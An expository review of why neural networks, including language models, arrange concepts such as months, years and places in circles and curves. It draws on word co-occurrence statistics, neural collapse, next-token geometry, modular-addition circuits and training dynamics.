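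### Why a straight probe can read a curved line

A linear probe can recover a date from a curve made of waves, because a sum of enough sines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues work out how many it takes. With the first r components of a concept that has D dimensions, the best probe's squared error, as a fraction of the variance of the true coordinates, is at most

(6/π²) / ((r/Vol_D)^(1/D) − √D/2),

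where Vol_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions (2 for a line, π for a disc). The bound therefore shrinks as r^(−1/D). To bring it down to 6%, a one-dimensional concept such as time needs about 21 components and a two-dimensional one such as location needs about 360.

The proof assumes that the concept's values are evenly spaced and wrap around, and that the components are ordered by increasing frequency. It doesn't use the components' amplitudes, because a probe can amplify a weak component by any amount. Many different curves therefore allow accurate decoding.

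Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the rest. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose sharply as r approached 60, the point at which a probe can first fit the training years exactly. Penalising large probe weights removed this peak.

### Tests on text and on trained models

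For the main tests, Karkada and colleagues used 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight, and estimated σ from the counts. The predicted geometry for months and years closely matches the word vectors. But they computed these vectors by diagonalising M* rather than by gradient descent, so the match tests only how symmetric the counts are. The earlier experiments with word2vec provide the evidence that training gives nearly the same vectors.

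Storan and colleagues repeated the test for months on text8, a much smaller extract of Wikipedia with 17 million tokens. Replacing each entry of M* with the average over all month pairs with the same gap accounts for 87% of the variation among the pairs. After rotation, the first four components match the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when the labels are shuffled. The median angle between neighbouring months in the plane of the main circle is 31 degrees, close to the 30 degrees that perfect symmetry would give.

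Comparing the prediction with a language model is a riskier test, because the prediction uses no measurements from the model. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the activations at the last token. As predicted, the months formed a loop and the years an open curve. The model's Gram matrix for years also has bright stripes that the theory does not predict. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations even though they are at least a century apart.

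Places are harder to analyse because the American states don't lie on a regular grid. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, chose the two constants by eye, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in the word vectors, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a piece of text into a single vector. For Gemma 2 2B, the comparison leaves out the first component, which mainly separates two-token names such as "West Virginia" from the rest. Geography therefore isn't the largest source of variation in that model's representations of the states, even when the prompt is about location.

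These matches make it likely that word statistics shape the language model's geometry, but they don't prove it. A loop with strong low frequencies and weak high ones could also result from another pressure on the network, such as a penalty on large weights. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words present in pieces of internet text. Correlations between the words produced clusters and cyclical arrangements. Such arrangements were more common in networks trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. This is evidence that the data are not the only influence on the geometry.

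### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues show that symmetries other than translation would also work. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the shifts that move every month by the same number of places. If a group's transformations leave the counts unchanged, the eigenvectors come from the group's irreducible representations, which are its basic building blocks. For shifts round a cycle, these are the familiar waves.

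In music, for example, one can transpose a chord to another key, or turn a major chord into a minor one by inverting it. If a table of how often the 24 major and minor chords appear together is unchanged by both operations, 19 numbers are enough to specify it. Such a table explains 82% of the variation in these co-occurrences in Bach's 371 chorales. The leading components place the chords around music theory's circle of fifths and match the predicted positions with a cosine similarity of 0.98. As with the months, these vectors are computed directly from the counts.

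For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation in three dimensions. The corresponding waves are spherical harmonics, the patterns in which a sphere vibrates. Storan and colleagues found them, in order of increasing frequency, in the activations of five of seven language models. This prediction used the similarities among the activations, so on its own it shows that the model's geometry is symmetric, but not that text caused the symmetry.

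The link to text is weaker for stars than for months. In text8, how often two stars appear together has almost no relation to their separation in the sky (a correlation of 0.01). Storan and colleagues therefore selected, from 24 astronomy books, the four in which the relation was significant. Vectors from those books match the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2. According to their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap. A large model could plausibly have trained on that much, but it also trained on a great deal of text like text8, and the theory doesn't explain why the astronomy books should outweigh it.

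### Deleting every pair of months

The months still form a loop after the counts of how often they appear together are deleted. Karkada and colleagues set Pᵢⱼ equal to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes the months' block of M* zero, and left the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out May, which is also a verb.) The inner products of these vectors also came close to the original, deleted counts.

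"December" and "January" get similar vectors because they appear near similar words, whether or not they ever appear together. "Ski", for example, appears near both more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues built a small co-occurrence table for the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, leaving out all month pairs, and recovered the calendar order. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". As they added more seasonal words, the reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of those words.

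A model with a hidden variable makes the argument precise. Let t be the time of year a passage is about, and let each seasonal word i have a favourite time tᵢ. The probability of the word at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a symmetric bump with average zero. If words appear independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K̃(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K̃(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The association between two words now depends only on the gap between their favourite times. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption for the months, follows here for all seasonal words together.

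Suppose g is a cosine of height A, so K̃ is a cosine of height A²/2, and N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. When A is small, the two waves with one cycle a year have eigenvalues of about NA²/4. Deleting the pairs among the twelve months changes the table by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about 12A²/4. This is about 12/N of the original eigenvalues, or 1.2% if there are a thousand seasonal words. By a standard theorem, eigenvectors move little when the change to the table is small compared with the gap between their eigenvalues and the others. The two yearly waves and the months' positions on them are therefore largely preserved.

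The circle also depends on the limited number of dimensions. If inner products had to match the edited table exactly, those between months would be zero and there would be no circle. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the model keeps the strong patterns shared by many words and loses most of the detail needed to reproduce those zeros.

This experiment shows that the loop does not depend on the month-month counts from which the first derivation started. The season, which affects many words at once, is a better candidate for the cause. However, the model gives every word the same seasonal profile and spreads the peaks evenly over the year, whereas "Christmas" presumably has a much sharper peak than "beach". The experiment also covers only word vectors, so it remains to be shown that a language model would keep its loop after such a deletion.

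A continuous hidden variable does not always produce a continuous loop in the model. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 vectors filled in the loop of the year, because there was a word for each position. There are no such words for the positions between weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that put a clock time before the name of a day. The time moved the day's vector at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The theory explains the positions of the seven points but does not cover the arcs between them.

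### Analogies and hierarchies

The same method explains why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, coded as +1 and −1. They assume that each attribute multiplies the probability of two words appearing together by its own factor, independently of the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the mutual information of words i and j is a constant plus

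γ₁rᵢrⱼ + γ₂fᵢfⱼ,

where r stands for royal, f for female, and γ₁ and γ₂ for the strength of each attribute. Vectors with the coordinates √γ₁ r and √γ₂ f reproduce this table exactly. King is then at (+, −), man at (−, −) and woman at (−, +), and the arithmetic gives (+, +), which is queen.

The logarithm is essential because, without it, multiplying out the factors leaves an extra term that gives each word a third coordinate proportional to rf. On that coordinate king, man and woman have the values −1, +1 and −1, so king − man + woman gives −3, while queen has +1. If the attributes have only weak effects of similar size, this coordinate comes late in the order of components, and a model with few dimensions omits it. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors based on the logarithm completed more analogies, and that the score levelled off as they added dimensions. They added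 0.01 before taking logarithms, which avoids the very large negative entries that ruin a direct fit to mutual information.

As with the months, deletion does little harm to analogies. Earlier work had shown this by removing the pairs that make up an analogy, such as king with queen and man with woman. In the model, this happens because a relation like gender affects the whole table, while deleting the pairs changes only one entry in each row. Karkada and colleagues combine the two models by giving each word both a season and a list of attributes, and show that the seasonal and attribute eigenvectors are perpendicular. The months can therefore form their circle in a vocabulary whose analogies form parallelograms.

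Both papers list hierarchies, such as animal, bird and sparrow, among the structures they leave unexplained. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, appear together more often. Under mild conditions on how co-occurrence counts fall with distance in the tree, the leading eigenvectors first separate the broad branches, then divide them into finer ones. Nava found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

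### Words in context

A table with one row per word represents a word the same way in every context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months on their own, the vector for "May" was off the circle in every layer. After the words "The month of the year is", the vector was off the circle at first but moved towards its proper place through the layers. The counts may explain the circle, but not how the network identifies this "May" as a month.

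A language model learns to predict the next token from everything before it, but a long context almost never occurs twice, so there are no shared continuations to count. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this extreme case in three artificial tasks where every input had hidden attributes and a unique label. Although the labels didn't link similar inputs, the representations grouped them by shared attributes early in training.

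Pairwise counts therefore can't be the only source of such geometry in networks that read whole contexts. They could still be the main source for the months. Short contexts do recur, and the models that Li and colleagues studied went through a training phase in which their predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences. If the loop of months forms during that phase, later training would only have to preserve it.

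## What the loss function favours in classifiers and in modular arithmetic

Word statistics may put the months in a loop early in training, but later training could remove it. Working out which representations minimise the loss is one way to find out. Theorists have done this most completely for image classifiers, where the representations that minimise the loss preserve no relations between the classes. If the classes were months, their calendar order would be lost.

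### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three architectures and seven standard datasets with the same number of images per class. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, and measured the last-layer activations. The vectors for images of one class shrank towards their average, the class mean. Once the overall average was subtracted, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its mean, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

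If the C class means are unit vectors that sum to zero, and every pair is separated by the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The class means therefore sit at the corners of a regular simplex, and no arrangement of C vectors can make all the angles wider.

Suppose a network learns to classify landscape photographs by the month they were taken. With twelve classes, every pair of class means has a cosine of −1/11, an angle of about 95 degrees, so January is as far from February as from July. PCA finds eleven components that each explain an eleventh of the variance, so no pair of components captures more variance than any other. A linear probe could find a circle with the months in calendar order as easily as one with them in alphabetical order.

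*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the collapse occurs on the training images but not on the test images. Papyan and colleagues had found that accuracy on new images improved as the collapse progressed, but the later paper gives several settings in which more collapse goes with worse performance. A network may therefore still represent an unseen photograph from late January nearer to February than to July.

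### Why the simplex is optimal

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed the simplified model behind most explanations. It ignores the layers that compute the last-layer vectors and lets the optimiser choose each vector freely. If H holds these vectors as columns and W holds the output weights, training minimises

CE(WH) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of weight decay.

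The answer is a simplex because of convexity and the symmetry between classes. The loss depends only on the table of scores L = WH, and the smallest penalty for splitting a given L into W and H is λ times the sum of L's singular values. If the vectors have at least C dimensions, the best L therefore minimises a convex function, so the average of several optimal tables is also optimal. Renaming the classes, say by swapping March and October throughout, changes neither the loss nor the penalty. Averaging an optimal table over all possible renamings therefore gives another optimal table, in which the right class always gets the same score and every wrong class gets the same lower score.

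Adding a constant to all the scores for one image doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and the penalty is smallest when those scores sum to zero. With one image per class, this leaves L = c(I − J/C), where J is a matrix of ones and c depends on λ. The split of L with the smallest penalty gives HᵀH = c(I − J/C). Dividing an off-diagonal entry by a diagonal one gives the cosine between two classes' vectors, which is −1/(C − 1). With many images per class, swapping two images of the same class doesn't change the loss either, so they receive the same vector.

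Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that the simplexes are this model's only minima and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. Any training method that escapes these saddles reaches a simplex. The researchers therefore fixed the output weights of an image classifier to a simplex from the start, which cut memory use by over 20% without hurting accuracy on new images.

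In a real network, changing the weights to move one image's vector also moves the others. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, report two criticisms of the simplified model, that its training dynamics differ from those of a whole network and that its optimum might too. They answer the second by showing that as a transformer or a residual network (an image network with skip connections) gets deeper, its best solutions approach those of the simplified model, provided that the classes are balanced and identical inputs always have the same label.

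Adding up the penalty on the weights suggests why depth helps. If L blocks of layers together have to move the vectors a fixed distance, each block has to move them only 1/L of the way. If each block has one weight matrix, the matrix has a size of order 1/L and a squared size of order 1/L², so the total penalty over all the blocks is of order 1/L. In a very deep network, moving the vectors therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, as the simplified model assumes. If each block multiplies two matrices, as ordinary transformers do, each matrix has a size of order 1/√L and the total penalty doesn't shrink as L grows. For such blocks, Súkeník and colleagues' theorem requires the strength of weight decay to go to zero as depth grows.

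This theorem concerns optima, and training might not reach them. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that gradient flow in a very wide three-layer network collapses the vectors within each class to a point. It doesn't prove that the class means then form a simplex. Súkeník and colleagues mention an earlier proof that covers the simplex, but it applies to wide networks whose last several layers are linear. Other proofs for deep networks also rely on strong assumptions.

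### Targets that keep the order

The simplex argument requires that any two classes can be swapped without changing the task. Classifiers usually meet this condition because their labels are one-hot, meaning that each label is a list with a one for the right class and zeros for all the others. If the right answer is January, the loss penalises "February" just as much as "July". A network can learn from the photographs that January resembles February, but the labels do not favour keeping that resemblance in the last layer.

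Other targets allow fewer swaps. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict numbers, such as a driver's speed and steering angle or a person's age from a photograph. On six datasets, the last-layer vectors collapsed onto a subspace with as many dimensions as the target has numbers. They also solved the simplified model for this case. Its solution for the months depends on how we write the target. The vectors form a flat circle in calendar order if the target is the point (cos 2πj/12, sin 2πj/12), and a line with December furthest from January if it is a number from 1 to 12. Andriopoulos and colleagues found no collapse without weight decay, but a very small amount was enough to produce it.

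A classifier can also preserve the order of its classes if the loss takes their ranks into account. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that the class means line up by rank in ordinal regression, where the network predicts whether an answer exceeds each of a series of thresholds.

Language models use the cross-entropy loss with one-hot targets, since each occurrence of a context in the training text has one next token. But a short context often recurs with different next tokens, and averaging its one-hot targets gives a list of probabilities. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, apply the simplified model to these averaged targets. They train it with weight decay and then let its strength λ go to zero, as a stand-in for very long training without weight decay.

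In this limit, the vectors keep growing, because the model would need an infinite difference in scores to give zero probability to tokens that never follow a context. Zhao and colleagues prove that the score table splits into a finite part, which encodes the relative frequencies of the tokens that do occur, and a part that grows without limit and depends only on the support matrix S. This matrix has a one where a token can follow a context and a zero elsewhere. The vectors for contexts with the same possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies differ.

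When every context has exactly one possible continuation and each token continues only one context, the theory reproduces the simplex. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues approximate the inner product of two context vectors by the number of next tokens the contexts share, minus a correction for centring. Suppose twelve contexts each mention a different month, and twelve seasonal words can follow them. Each word can follow five consecutive months, so each month has five possible words. January and February share four words, January and March share three, and January and June share none. The correction is 5²/V, where V is the number of words, or about 2.08 in this example.

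| Months apart | Shared next words | Cosine, overlapping words | Cosine, one-hot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.09 |

The calendar order returns even though the loss function is the same. Renaming the months now changes the task, unless the renaming shifts them all by the same number of places or reverses their order. Du and colleagues derived circulant Gram matrices from this kind of symmetry.

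Other patterns of overlap give other shapes. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", which only certain plants and animals can complete. The strongest component of the centred support matrix separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The overlaps follow a tree, so the representations form clusters within clusters.

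Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities between the transformer's context vectors closely resembled those they had computed from the support matrix alone.

This limit probably doesn't describe large models. The theory requires at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, but Gemma 2 2B has about 2,300 dimensions for 256,000 tokens. A support matrix also treats a word that follows "January" once in a billion sentences the same as one that follows it constantly. In a large enough corpus, nearly every seasonal word will follow every month, so the months will have almost identical sets of next words, and the theory predicts that their vectors will point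 in almost the same direction. Any loop would have to come from the finite part, which holds the frequencies. The loops in large models therefore fit the theory better if training stops long before this limit, as it does in practice.

### Straight directions for yes-or-no concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss to derive straight directions for concepts. In its model, each token corresponds to a different combination of hidden yes-or-no variables, such as royal or female, and every possible combination has a token. A context fixes some variables and leaves the rest random. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. A concept has a linear representation if changing it always moves the token's output vector in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel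 to "woman" minus "man".

They give two reasons why this should happen, the first of which is statistical. If the odds of the female word against the male one are the same in every context that doesn't specify gender, the difference between the two words' output vectors must have the same inner product with the vectors of all those contexts. This forces the difference vectors for all such word pairs to be parallel, at least within the space these contexts span.

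The second reason is the implicit bias of gradient descent, which acts through the contexts that do specify gender. After a context that fixes "female", the probability of "king" should be zero, so the score difference between "queen" and "king" should be as large as possible. After a context that fixes "male", it should be as negative as possible. Let Δ be the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king", and let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of the female and male contexts. Jiang and colleagues study the loss

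exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

Any sufficiently long Δ with Δ · f₁ > 0 and Δ · f₀ < 0 makes this loss small, so the loss alone doesn't determine a direction. But gradient descent on an exponential loss makes Δ grow without limit, and its direction approaches the one that separates f₁ from f₀ with the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" is trained on the same two contexts, so it converges to the same direction from any starting point. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, f₁ − f₀ also aligns with Δ.

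In simulations with three to seven variables, differences for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. The variables influenced one another at random, so the equal odds in the first argument can't fully explain this alignment. Training with Adam gave similar results. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept aligned much less closely, while those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The theorems about gradient descent cover only contexts that fix a single variable and leave the rest unspecified, and such contexts are a small part of next-token prediction.

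The theory doesn't explain curves, because a variable with two values gives two points, which always lie on a line. Many such variables together could form a curve. For example, a year could have the variables "after 1910", "after 1920" and so on, each with its own direction, all perpendicular and equally long. Each decade then adds a step at right angles to the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two years grows in proportion to the time between them. But Jiang and colleagues' theorems don't apply to this code, because they require a token for every combination of values, and no year is after 1920 but not after 1910. We would also have put the order of the years into the variables ourselves.

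### The circles in modular addition

The classifiers so far only had to name a class, but a network trained on modular addition must also compute with the classes. Such networks develop circles without being trained on any text. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113, where numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do after 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number is an arbitrary token and the labels are one-hot, so neither encodes the order of the numbers, such as 5 coming before 6.

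They found that the trained lookup table consisted almost entirely of cosine and sine waves with five frequencies k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns over the 113 numbers. With w = 2πk/113, each frequency places the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. The attention and neuron layers multiply the coordinates of the two inputs and combine the products using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
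sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos w(a + b − c), summed over the five frequencies. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

The network memorised the training pairs long before it could answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit of waves formed gradually during this delay. Accuracy on new pairs then rose abruptly when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

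The numbers on these circles have a cyclic symmetry, but unlike the months on their loop, they are far from being in sequence. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 52, the consecutive numbers 5 and 6 are almost opposite. If all five frequencies have equal weight, consecutive numbers have an average cosine of −0.39.

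### Maximising the margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from the loss. The margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs of inputs, between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights make every gap larger, so margins should be compared at a fixed total weight size. As weight decay goes to zero, the networks that minimise the cross-entropy loss approach the largest possible margin for the size of their weights. Simon and colleagues describe the corresponding limit of training, in which weight decay is tiny and time is unlimited. Training then first minimises the loss and afterwards reduces the weights as far as it can without raising the loss.

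Morwani and colleagues' network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Its score for the answer c is

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c),

where u, v and w are the neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. They measure the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and taking the cube root. For a prime p greater than 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they prove that in every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's u, v and w are cosine waves of one shared frequency. The phase of w equals the sum of the phases of u and v. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

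A calculation for p = 113 shows why more frequencies help. With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer is next to the correct one on the circle, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.998. A second frequency puts that wrong answer at a different position on another circle, so few wrong answers score well on both. The next table compares three choices of equally weighted frequencies. Each choice has the same total size of weights, divided among the neurons. The table gives the margin relative to the score that one frequency could achieve for the correct answer.

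| Frequencies used | Margin, fixed sum of cubes | Margin, fixed sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Nanda and colleagues' five | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

The columns differ because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights. Spreading a fixed sum of cubes over more neurons leaves the total output unchanged, but spreading a fixed sum of squares over r times as many neurons divides the total output by √r. The choice of norm in the theorem therefore affects the geometry. Ordinary weight decay penalises squares, which may partly explain why trained networks often use only a few frequencies, although Nanda and colleagues' transformer isn't this quadratic network.

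It affects the geometry a great deal, in fact. Suppose the network uses all 56 frequencies equally, with neurons of the same size and evenly spread phases. The inner product of the input weights for two numbers a and a′ is then proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a − a′)/113),

which is 56 if the numbers are equal and −1/2 otherwise. Every pair of numbers has a cosine of −1/112, so the numbers form the same simplex as in neural collapse. Each neuron still traces a clean wave, and plotting any one frequency still gives a circle, but the cloud of points as a whole has no loop in it. The theorem derives the form of the neurons' weights. A closed curve in activation space also requires the network to prefer some frequencies over others, and the margin gives it no reason to prefer any particular one.

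This is because multiplying every number by the same factor preserves addition. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 14a + 14b = 14c modulo 113. The task is the same after this renaming, so a loss that depends only on the task favours neither counting order nor steps of eight.

The months have the same ambiguity. Multiplying by 5 preserves addition modulo 12, so a network that only had to add months could arrange them round the circle as January, June, November, April, September, February and so on, as long as it reordered the numbers to be added in the same way. Calendar arithmetic could favour some circle of months, but it can't explain why the circle in language models follows calendar order.

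### Two computations for one task

The form of the circuit isn't unique either. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues describe two ways in which transformers add with circles. The Clock is the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, which multiplies coordinates to add the angles. The Pizza averages the two input points instead. The midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

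The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, which the network must compute, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which slice of the disc contains the midpoint.

If a and b lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, and it is hard to tell which slice it falls in. The network compensates by also using circles with other frequencies, on which the same two numbers aren't opposite.

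The Clock and the Pizza both start with numbers on circles and answer correctly, but they represent pairs of numbers differently. The Clock puts all pairs with the same sum at one point on a circle, while the Pizza spreads them along a diameter, and all the pairs together fill a disc. Zhong and colleagues obtained one or the other by varying the network's width and how far its attention could depart from a plain average. Some networks ran several versions of these methods in parallel. The task and the loss therefore don't determine the shape of the representation in the layers between input and output.

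### What holds wherever training stops

Some theories make a weaker claim that doesn't require training to find the best solution. The neural feature ansatz (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) is an empirical rule that, for a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is proportional to a power of the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. This means the layer's weights keep the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. *FACT* (Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) derives an alternative from the condition that the gradient with respect to the weights is zero when training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ and layer input h, this condition gives λWᵀW = −average of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ, where ℓ is the loss on one example. The formula matches trained networks better than the ansatz does, explains why the ansatz usually works,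 and reproduces grokking in modular arithmetic. Both results constrain which input directions the weights keep and how strongly, but not how the values of a concept are arranged along those directions. For example, a circle of months in calendar order and one in alphabetical order in the same plane could both satisfy them.

### How training picks the frequencies

We have to follow a network's training to find out which frequencies it learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. All neurons are dormant at first, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron barely grows, but it turns towards the direction in which it could best reduce the remaining error. Once it is well aligned, it grows rapidly, the loss drops, and the active neurons readjust to minimise the loss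 together. The remaining dormant neurons then turn towards the error that is left. The method treats the alignment of dormant neurons and the readjustment of active ones as alternating steps, and it predicts when each drop in the loss occurs and how large it is. For linear networks, it reproduces the ordered learning of modes.

For modular addition in a quadratic network, the method predicts that the network learns one frequency at a time. Each number a is represented by a fixed list of p values rotated by a places, rather than by an arbitrary token, and the correct output is the same list rotated by a + b places. The network learns the frequencies that make up this list from strongest to weakest. Kunin and colleagues derive both the waves and their order from gradient descent, whereas the margin theorem gives only the final state.

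With one-hot inputs, the list contains all frequencies at equal strength. The rule then predicts no order, and small differences in the starting weights presumably decide which frequencies come first. This would explain why the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found look arbitrary.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to longer sums and to other groups, including those where order matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. A two-layer network learns the group's irreducible representations one at a time, in an order that again depends on how strongly each is present in the inputs. The network can learn the task perfectly, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. These results are for small networks with hand-made inputs. Simon and colleagues point out that no framework yet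 unifies the solvable nonlinear models.

The dependence on the inputs suggests that a language model's calendar arithmetic might take the order of the months from text. In word vectors, the wave with one cycle a year is the strongest component of the months. If a later layer received such vectors and had to learn calendar sums, then by the rule of Kunin and colleagues it would use the yearly wave first, and its circle would run in calendar order. This would settle whether the circle runs in steps of one month or five, which the arithmetic can't determine by itself, but nobody has tested it in a language model.

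## What architecture contributes

A network has to learn the order of the months from data, because no architecture contains it. But the network's width, its nonlinear operations and the connections between its layers also affect what training produces. Each could force a manifold to exist, allow one to exist, or change the shape of one that has another cause.

### What continuity guarantees

Every layer is a continuous function, so inputs that form a closed curve, like the photographs of the turning cup, produce activations that also form a closed curve.

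This does not guarantee that a layer keeps distinct inputs distinct. If the inputs are points (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle and a layer's output depends only on the sine, the layer sends θ and 180° − θ to the same point and folds the circle onto a line segment. If all of a layer's ReLU units receive negative inputs for every point on the circle, the layer maps the whole circle to a single point.

Folding requires special weights, though. A layer with random weights, at least as many units as inputs, and an activation function that always increases, such as tanh, almost surely sends different inputs to different outputs. A narrower layer has to discard some directions, but a random projection of a smooth loop into more than three dimensions almost never makes the loop cross itself. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on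 continuous manifolds*, therefore assume that, under weak constraints, a layer's activations have the same topology as its inputs. In their experiments, training produces the special weights that do not preserve the topology.

### How training stretches and folds an inherited shape

Like that paper, *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures distortion with Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of distances on curved surfaces. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations at some input. A small step dx in the input moves the activations by J dx, whose squared length is dxᵀJᵀJ dx. The matrix g = JᵀJ is the metric, and √det g is the factor by which the network magnifies a small area around that input.

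Zavatone-Veth and colleagues first derive the metric of an untrained layer with normally distributed weights, in the limit of infinite width. The inner product of the activations for inputs x and y becomes the average of φ(w · x + b)φ(w · y + b) over the random weights w and b, where φ is the activation function. The weight distribution is the same in every direction, so this average depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them.

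In a random layer, if the inputs are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, the similarity of two activation vectors depends only on the gap between their inputs. Modell and colleagues had to assume this property. But if the inputs are the twelve months as one-hot vectors, they all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Every pair of activation vectors is then equally similar, and the months form a simplex, because a random layer can preserve an order already present in its inputs but can't create one.

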